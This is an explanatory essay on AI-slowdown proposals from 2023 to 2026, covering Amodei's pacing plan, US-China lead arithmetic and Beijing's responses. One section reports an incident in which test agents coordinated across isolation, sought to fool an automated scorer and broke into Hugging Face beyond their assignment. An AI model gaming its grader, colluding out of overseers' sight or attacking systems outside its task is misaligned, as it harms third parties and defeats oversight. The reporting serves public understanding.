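# How governments read AI companies' calls to slow frontier development

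## Calls to slow AI from 2023 to 2026, and the terms of the dispute

Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and, most recently, the heads of leading AI companies have publicly called for slower development of the most capable AI systems. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for such a slowdown, and Sam Altman, chief executive of its rival OpenAI, agreed that one was needed. The Chinese and US governments each saw the proposal as benefiting the other side. The Chinese government called the plan containment, meaning a policy of limiting a rival state's growth in power, while US President Donald Trump said that slowing down would serve China.

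### The vocabulary

Frontier development means building the most capable general AI models at a given time. General models can write, program and reason across many subjects, unlike systems built for one job, such as reading X-rays. Anyone who writes a rule about frontier development has to pick a threshold, which becomes outdated as models improve. In March 2023, campaigners set theirs at GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

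People who want to slow frontier AI development ask for different things. A pause would halt the training of models above some level of capability. Pacing would slow the growth of capabilities without halting training, so that safety work can keep up. A permanent ban would rule out some class of system. The choice affects both cost and enforcement. To check a pause, an inspector needs to know whether a large training run is under way. To check a pacing agreement, the inspector also needs an accepted measure of how fast capabilities are growing. The AI employees who asked for pacing in 2026 conceded that the tools for it do not yet exist.

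Export controls are government limits on selling goods or technology abroad. In AI they apply mainly to the specialised chips that companies use to train large models and to the equipment for making those chips. They also affected models in 2026, when Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline for several weeks so that the company could comply, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

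Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, with or without the owner's permission. It costs far less than developing a comparable model from scratch, so a follower can use it to cut the leader's lead, which is the time the follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download and run. Nobody can recall those copies, which complicates any plan to control the pace of development. During a dispute over open weights in July 2026, Anthropic denied ever having advocated a ban on open-weight models and, in the same statement, asked for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (Willison, 2026).

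### Four public calls

The first widely signed letter was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols under outside audit, while lawmakers set up regulators, tracked large pools of computing power and made developers liable for harm. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained nine days later that the demand did not extend to AI research in general or to products already on the market.

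By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. Most of the prominent signatories were academics, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but some were businessmen, such as Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak. A few researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also signed, as did the head of one smaller developer, Stability AI. The institute's list of leading signatories includes no chief executive of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic.

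Those three executives, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, did sign the next text. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), published on 30 May, said in a single sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and professors from Chinese universities also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. The statement did not call for a slowdown, so signatories could keep training larger models without breaking any promise. The same day, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility that it was a marketing ploy. But these executives were warning of catastrophe some three years before they asked anyone to slow down, which matters when judging their later calls.

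On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support. It used "superintelligence" to mean AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The coalition was much more politically diverse than in 2023. It included Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories.

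Signatories disagreed about what the statement called for. One, writing in Asia Times, called it a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Russell, in a comment that Hardin reproduces, described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures and denied that it was a ban or even a moratorium "in the usual sense". The statement falls short of a permanent ban because it sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition. But it sets no review date and does not say who decides when consensus has been reached, so in practice the prohibition could last indefinitely.

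Earlier pressure came largely from outside the companies, and the 2025 campaign was openly hostile to them. The letter of 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", came from their own staff. A copy of the list made that day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). A day later the total was 1,224, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, which reprints the letter. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies.

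The signatories argued that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that if they succeed, capabilities could grow faster than anyone can understand or control the resulting systems. They said that competition presses each company and each country not to slow down alone, and that the means of slowing down together are missing. They asked Washington to work with other countries on the technical methods and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier". They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Critics who wanted stronger action found the request much too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who considers extinction a real possibility, complained that the signatories were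 soft-pedalling.

The letter may not represent the industry as a whole. thezvi quotes a count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of those at Google's AI operation. Nearly half of all the signatories came from Anthropic, and Musk's AI company was notably absent. The organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so the low percentages don't show that most staff disagreed. In July, the claim that "the labs want this" rested on the support of about 1,200 employees, including a number of senior executives, and of the two companies that endorsed the letter.

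The chief executives soon went further. In late July Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He had thought that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, the work of making an AI system's aims match those of its developers.

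This shift toward insiders makes the calls harder to judge. Insiders have seen unreleased models and internal incident logs, so their warnings carry information that a professor's letter could not. They also have money at stake in any resulting rules. The Indian Express pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei's essay appeared.

### The attack on Hugging Face

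Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind. One was AI's growing role in building its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement. The other was a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August, are the most detailed public accounts. For the METR report, two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a colleague from the research group Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

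OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, under reduced safeguards, with a test called ExploitGym. Tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working alone on a task, were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks the agents later discussed among themselves.

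On 8 July an agent stuck on such a task left a message in shared internal software, and other agents found it. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they had a general method for producing correct answers without doing the tasks. They kept going because they wrongly assumed in their written reasoning that OpenAI's automatic scorer would also check how each answer had been obtained. The scorer made no such check, so the work that followed gained them nothing. Hundreds of agents worked on ways to fool the scorer, and this led to the attack on Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part in the attack, some after noting in their reasoning that the target was outside their assignment.

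Early press reports said the agents stole test answers. METR concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information on how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, and the company publicly disclosed its responsibility on 21 July, a week before the employees' letter.

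The evidence for what the agents did is good, with some limits. OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's text, though the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. They also had to rely on AI tools they describe as often unreliable for much of the reading, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the scope of their investigation.

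The implications of the incident are more contested. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Amodei granted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but argued that within six to twelve months a more capable, equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Neither investigation tested this forecast. A sceptic could also read the episode as one company's failure. An OpenAI team had noticed agents leaving messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise this was going on. The remedy would then be better containment at OpenAI, and the rest of the industry could carry on as before. Amodei replied that similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

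The idea of pacing predates the attack. Anthropic had published its research on recursive self-improvement in June, and the employees' letter does not mention Hugging Face. The attack gave advocates of pacing a documented case to cite, and Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios.

### Securitization and threat inflation

Each of these calls contains a threat narrative, a public account of a danger with a named source and a proposed response. International relations scholars analyse such accounts with two concepts, which commentators tend to conflate.

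The concept of securitization comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, whose 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* shifted attention from threats to the process by which an issue becomes a security matter, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) recounts. A speaker presents an issue as a threat to survival to justify measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The threat can be to the economy, the environment, society or the political order, as well as to a state's territory. If the audience rejects the claim, the attempt remains only a "securitising move", in the terms of E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*. Migration across the US–Mexico border is a standard example of successful securitization. Once politicians had framed migrants as a danger to society and the nation, the state could justify emergency measures as severe as separating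 young children from their parents and detaining them. E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border* traces this history back to the early 1980s.

A securitized danger can be real, as when a government securitizes a deadly epidemic. The term describes what a speaker is doing with a danger and leaves open how large the danger is. The concept also distinguishes the two AI texts of 2023. The extinction statement used the language of survival but proposed no exceptional measure for anyone to accept, whereas the pause letter proposed one, a government moratorium.

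To accuse someone of threat inflation, by contrast, is to say that they claim a greater danger than the available evidence supports. The usual example is the case the American government made in 2002 and 2003 for invading Iraq. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, judged the administration's claims greatly exaggerated and in some respects "wholly baseless", although information that exposed their weakness was available at the time. People can inflate a threat that they believe in. Robin (2013), in *Bush Did Not Simply Lie in the Run-up to the Iraq War*, thought the story that officials lied was "too easy", since what they said lay well within the normal way of talking about national security.

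### Danger, sincerity and fit

The argument about AI companies therefore involves three questions: whether the danger is real, whether the speaker is sincere, and whether the proposed measure fits the danger. Incident reports and tests of models are evidence about the danger. Evidence about sincerity comes from what a speaker has given up, or was already saying before there was anything to gain. Fit depends on whether the measure would reduce the danger at all, and on how its drawbacks compare with those of the alternatives.

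An answer to one question does not settle the others. If a company publicised the Hugging Face attack purely to win rules that would burden its competitors, the attack would still have happened and METR's findings would stand. Amodei could believe every word of his forecast and still be wrong about what a swarm of agents will be able to do within a year. A proposal can also be a good fit even if the danger is in doubt. Someone who thinks runaway AI progress unlikely might still support the employees' letter, because preparing the tools for a slowdown is a small burden compared with needing them and not having them.

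A call to slow down is hardest to judge when the danger is real and the speaker is sincere but the proposed measure is doubtful. Amodei's proposals include outside evaluators inside AI companies and tighter limits on chips for China and on distillation. The evaluators are clearly relevant to what went wrong in July, when the agents escaped from an American company's own test environment. Chip controls are relevant only indirectly, through the argument that American companies can slow down only if China cannot catch up in the meantime. A reader can accept the warning and the evaluators and still reject the tighter limits.

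## The companies' case: slow down, but keep a lead over China

Amodei wants American companies to slow down, but he also wants the United States to stay well ahead of China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay of 12 September 2026, he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, so he accompanied his call for safety with a list of measures against China.

### The September essay

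Amodei was reacting to the attack on Hugging Face and to AI's growing role in building its successors, which he thinks has made progress "drastically faster" since the summer. He believes people who called for a pause earlier could not explain what anyone would do with the extra time. He argued that today's models, unlike those of 2023, can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can watch these failures happen and work out how to prevent them. He thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

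His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. The steps need not happen strictly in that order.

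*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument in order to attack it. Amodei wrote that any slowdown among democracies should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If American companies slow by more than that, he argued, Chinese projects that are not pacing themselves will pull ahead. He feared that Chinese developers would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if those risks did no harm, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

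Amodei wants a bigger lead over China because the size of the lead limits how much American companies can slow down. He would stop selling China advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, crack down on chip smuggling, prevent unauthorised distillation and tighten security at the AI companies. He predicted that these measures, if carried out well, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", when he expects AI to matter most in geopolitics. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted that sentence the next day, in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*. Amodei also urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. NDTV points out that remote access is harder to deal with, because Chinese companies can rent the best American chips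 in Southeast Asian data centres without importing any.

Amodei had explained in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, why he thinks a lead matters so much. He described powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", whose owner could assign ten million of them to military strategy, ten million to making drones and ten million to weapons research. He wrote that a nation three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

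### The five principles of Part 2

Amodei published a sequel on 30 November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes the timing, a few weeks before Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He said authoritarian states must not be the first to build AI, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He asked for legislation based on five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out in detail:

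1. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as when they release it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or outside testers with a government licence, would test and audit models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release, or even its training and use inside the company.
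3. Companies would have to admit independent evaluators with access close to that of an employee.
4. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. The regulator could extend the wait.
5. Models at a given level of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security, and the authorities could stop the training or deployment of any that fell short.

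The rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier. They would set a minimum that individual states could exceed in most areas. A company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

The waiting period, the most novel of these, is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to the proposal, Amodei compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The rod keeps the reaction from running away. The wait is meant to do the same for self-improvement, and it would also give researchers time to study a new model before that model helps build the next.

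Amodei's second essay discusses China less than his first. He restated his third step as cooperation with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he applauded the White House for setting up a hotline with Beijing to report AI incidents. He also backed three bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, according to thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He now put more emphasis on the point that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

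### What the other executives endorsed

Senior people at rival companies had also been moving toward support for a slowdown. On 6 September, six days before Amodei's essay, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. He did not make a slowdown conditional on keeping a lead over China.

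Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported Amodei's proposal soon after it appeared, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Altman warned that humans could lose control of AI systems and that one person or company could end up with too much power (Kumari (2026), *AI slow down*). On power, Amodei mainly fears that the Chinese Communist Party will end up with it. When Trump dismissed the slowdown, Altman replied that it could win Trump the Nobel Peace Prize, which makes sense only if Altman was imagining a deal with another government.

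In these reported statements, the executives endorsed pacing and, in Altman's case, evaluators, but they did not address the chip controls or the crackdown on distillation. This is weak evidence that they disagree with those measures, since an executive who agrees with an essay in general may not go through it point by point. But the claim that AI companies want to hold China back is different from the claim that they want to slow down, and the evidence for it comes mainly from Amodei and Anthropic.

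### How much time a lead can buy

If the leading country is four months ahead and stops for twelve months while its rival continues at the same pace, the rival catches up after four months. When the pause ends, the country that stopped is eight months behind.

Slowing down instead of stopping makes a country's lead last longer, but it gains no more time for safety work than stopping would. At half speed, a leader loses half a month of its lead every month, so a four-month lead lasts eight months. In those eight months it makes the progress it could have made in four, which gives it four extra months for safety work. At three-quarters speed the lead lasts sixteen months, and the gain is again four months. However a country spreads its slowdown, the extra time it can gain before a rival moving at a steady pace catches up equals the lead it started with.

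This is why someone can consistently want both a slowdown and a lead. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. According to Freedom Bunker, he says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so the existing lead would at best cover the low end of what he wants. In a policy document on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic set the goal of locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would cover the full range. If China will not agree to slow down, then on this arithmetic the chip controls have to provide the time for any safety work that the present lead is too short to cover.

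The proposed waiting period would also use up some of the lead over China. If every wait delayed the next generation of models by its full length, a six-month lead would cover two waits of 90 days, and a twelve-month lead would cover six waits of 60 days. The actual delays should be shorter, because researchers could keep working with their older models during each wait.

Some people who are more worried than Amodei accept the arithmetic and conclude that a lead is not enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown by both countries. If that failed, he would fall back on developing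 as slowly as possible without losing to China, while trying to slow China down as well. This fallback is close to Amodei's plan, but the two disagree about what to try first.

### Whether China would keep its pace

The arithmetic so far assumes that China would keep its pace if American companies slowed down, which may well be wrong. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and so faces less wind. They train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy specialised training data once it is cheap, so an American slowdown would leave them with less to build on.

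The article's figures show roughly how much this matters. The research group Epoch finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that America's advantage in computing power alone should produce a lead of about thirteen months, and that Chinese companies recover about half of it through distillation. If American companies stopped for twelve months, Chinese companies would soon run out of new American models to copy. On their own computing power they would have started about thirteen months behind, so after a year they would be roughly level, rather than five months ahead as the seven-month gap would suggest. However, the estimate of what distillation contributes rests on scarce evidence.

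Advocates of Amodei's plan should not count this twice. If a crackdown on distillation worked, the American lead might grow from seven months to thirteen, but China would then be developing independently and would no longer slow down when American companies did. On these figures, the United States could slow down by about thirteen months at most, with or without the crackdown.

The lag figures are uncertain. Epoch dates models by their public release, and American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, so the true lead is probably longer. ChinaTalk adds two months for this. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a similar lag of six and a half months across dozens of tests, and notes that most leading Chinese developers publish their best models for anyone to download. Such comparisons are therefore largely between open-weight and closed models, while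 other published lags cover only hacking tasks. Neither kind measures the overall gap between the two countries.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and would rather not measure the lead in months. As AI systems take over more of the research, whoever has more computing power can run more artificial researchers and more experiments, so a country that slowed down could speed up again quickly if it had to. He considers several ways this could go wrong, including export controls failing or China pooling its computing power while American companies cannot. His argument makes a slowdown look less risky than Amodei's rule suggests, but it depends just as much on the chip controls.

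### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled the link between leads and safety mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise everyone suffers a disaster.

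A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

In a race between two teams that know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *d* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower will therefore cut its safety to win whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without provoking this, so it chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, which leaves a 1 − *d*/*e* probability of disaster. If its lead is larger than the enmity, it chooses complete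 safety.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the risk in the model is 70 per cent. Doubling the lead to 0.6 cuts it to 40 per cent, while equally matched enemies take no precautions at all. Amodei is counting on this effect of a lead, and he described the worry behind it long before his 2026 essays. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the frontier, an interviewer from the newsletter ChinaTalk asked how someone who had warned about racing could support export controls. Amodei answered that the two "aren't really opposed" and that he worried about the United States and China being equally matched.

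But halving the enmity, from 1 to 0.5, also cuts the risk from 70 to 40 per cent. A measure that lengthens the lead but embitters the rival can therefore leave the risk unchanged. If chip controls doubled the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 and also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk would be 40 per cent before and after. Nobody has measured the lead or the enmity for the United States and China, so the model cannot settle whether the controls help, but it does give advocates of controls a reason to consider their effect on enmity.

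The model also complicates Amodei's case, because the lead that matters in it is the lead over the nearest rival, whoever that is. By his own estimate, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and stopping chip sales to China does not change that. For any company to use the national lead for safety, companies in democratic countries have to coordinate first, or at least at the same time.

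The model omits agreements and copying between teams, assumes a single winner, and does not measure in months. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. This complicates pacing, because inspectors would need an accepted measure of those capabilities.

### Safety or dominance

The main objection to Amodei's proposal is that someone who wanted American dominance and cared nothing for alignment would also want to deny China chips, stop distillation and keep the largest possible lead. This objection has some support, because Amodei and Anthropic asked for the lead before they asked for the slowdown. In the June essay, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would be well placed to "contain and outcompete the regimes that remain committed to repression", although he hoped the whole world would eventually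 join it. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic was urging Washington to tighten export controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap.

The reply is that only a country with a lead can give up some of it to work on safety. Anthropic adds that a large lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. Amodei's interview with ChinaTalk also counts in his favour, since in it he connected export controls with the danger of a race well before he called for a slowdown.

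The weak point in the reply is that a country cannot use up its lead and also keep it "as large as possible". Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That can be true only if the measures slow China at least as much as pacing slows the United States. If they work less well than he hopes, somebody has to decide how much of the lead to give up, and his rule sets a maximum for the slowdown but no minimum. A government could widen the lead, use none of it for safety and still follow the rule. The compulsory waiting period in Part 2 would partly fix this by forcing companies to use up some time.

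### How dangerous a Chinese lead would be

The companies' case assumes that a Chinese lead would be a disaster, or close to one. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI at work in its factories and hospitals. Turning a better model into drones would also require finding minerals, building factories, training engineers and moving the finished weapons to where the fighting is.

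Amodei's comparison with marines and swordsmen is only a partial answer, because it describes a gap of three years and the present gap is under a year. He probably has in mind that a gap of a few months could matter much more than it does now if AI progress keeps accelerating. But that is a forecast, and how much it would matter to lose a small lead depends on whether it is correct.

Amodei's claim about alignment is even weaker. Shultz objects that Amodei gives no evidence that Chinese developers care less about losing control of their systems. The claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" these risks is also hard to believe, because Amodei's essay opens with an American company's agents attacking Hugging Face and admits to milder incidents at Anthropic.

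Bauschard finds a deeper inconsistency in how Amodei describes AI. Amodei warns in his writing on safety that AI may escape human control, but in his writing on China he seems to treat the same systems as obedient tools of the state that owns them. Amodei could answer that these are two separate dangers, and he does say that China would be dangerous "even if" it avoided the alignment risks. The objection still weakens the case for a large American lead, because who has these systems first matters much less if nobody can control them.

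Bauschard also worries about how China's leaders would respond to a large American lead. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if they believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Amodei's promise of a much wider lead within three to five years would give them a deadline for acting.

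## Beijing's reading: a slowdown designed to contain China

Amodei published his first essay on Saturday 12 September 2026. By the following Monday a Foreign Ministry spokesman, a Communist Party newspaper and several Chinese scholars had criticised it, and China's minister of state security had published an essay about the dangers of AI. These statements are hard to treat as a single Chinese response. The speakers differ a good deal in rank, and the minister, the most senior of them, did not mention Amodei's proposal.

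### Who replied, and with what authority

When a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the essay on Monday, he said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He also called for AI development that is open, inclusive, ethical and good for everyone, according to Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026). The ministry is the only Chinese government department that holds a press conference every working day, according to the Shanghai news site SHINE, so its spokesmen must comment on whatever is in the news. Guo's answer has official weight because he speaks for the government, but it commits Beijing to very little. In these reported remarks, he objected to the tone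 and the rivalry but neither accepted nor refused a slowdown.

The accusation of containment came from the Global Times, a tabloid owned by the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. In an editorial on Sunday, it said the essay might look like a rational statement about safety but was really a "Cold War playbook". The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* quotes the editorial as saying the true aim was "to attempt to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) has a fuller summary, in which the Global Times describes a plan to choke off Chinese development, let the gap widen, and only then negotiate a slowdown with Beijing. Such an editorial shows what the Party is happy to see in print, but it does not bind the government, and its language can be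 much ruder than a diplomat's.

Chen Yixin outranks all of them. He is minister of state security and secretary of the ministry's Party committee, and his essay appeared on Sunday in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. But he did not mention the calls to slow down, and Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) found no sign that the timing was coordinated. The essay is good evidence of how the security services think about AI, but not of what they think about Amodei. In one passage that bears on the dispute, Chen warned that countries ahead in AI may invoke national security to impose technology controls, monopolise industry standards and build closed ecosystems. Xi Jinping had objected in July to stretching the concept of national security, so the general suspicion extends to the top of the Chinese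 system, whatever the leadership thought of Chen's essay.

The scholars carry the least authority, and the Global Times chose which of them to quote. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, called Amodei's proposals "inappropriate", "groundless" and "hostile". He said it was contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to widen the lead over it. Xiao Qian, vice dean of an institute for international AI governance at Tsinghua University, thought Amodei wanted to protect his company from Chinese open-source models, which compete with it on cost and performance. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that being seen as "strategic infrastructure" raises an AI company's policy importance and valuation, but he added that long-term risks deserve serious attention.

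### What the Commerce Ministry was answering

Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, makes the reaction sound more official than it was. Stan wrote that China's Commerce Ministry had called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", which would mean that an economic ministry with the power to retaliate had attacked Amodei's plan by name. WYSO instead links the ministry's remarks to an American accusation about distillation.

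The text from China's Ministry of Commerce, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), supports WYSO. It is dated 9 September, three days before the essay appeared. The spokesperson was answering a question about an 8 September advisory in which three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and called the advisory further evidence of American "technological hegemony". Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) uses "another proof" in its translation of the same sentence. The phrase in Stan's article is almost certainly from a third translation, attached to the wrong event.

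The correction matters because the statement ended with a threat and an offer, neither of which was a response to a proposed slowdown. The ministry promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies on the pretext of fighting distillation, and said China was willing to hold constructive talks on AI as an equal. The spokesperson's complaint that Washington ties the interests of particular companies to national security does fit Amodei's essay well.

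### Staying second

The argument behind the editorial is better than its language. An equal slowdown keeps the leader ahead and, measured in time, lengthens its lead. By Epoch's average, Chinese models trail American ones by seven months. If both countries agreed to develop at half speed, Chinese companies would need fourteen months instead of seven to reach today's American level. If both froze their capabilities, China would stay behind for as long as the freeze lasted.

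A ceiling would be better for the country that is behind. If the two countries agreed to train nothing beyond the present American level, Chinese companies could keep advancing until they reached it, which would take seven months. The pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 was roughly a ceiling of this kind, since it applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4.

Amodei rejects a pause and wants to widen the American lead before any joint slowdown begins. If export controls on chips produced a lead of 18 months, the middle of Anthropic's target range, and both countries then went to half speed, Chinese companies would need three years to reach the level the Americans had on the day of the agreement. Amodei would also keep the controls in place during the slowdown. On these terms, China would be agreeing to stay in second place indefinitely, slowing down while the United States went on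 denying it the chips it needs to catch up.

Amodei's image of swordsmen facing marines makes this harder to accept. A Chinese official who thinks he is exaggerating has little reason to slow down, and one who believes him has a very strong reason to reject a three-year gap. Chen, as translated in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers." Someone with that view would find little comfort in an American promise to use the lead for safety research, and would have to take the promise on trust because the tools for checking a pacing agreement do not exist yet.

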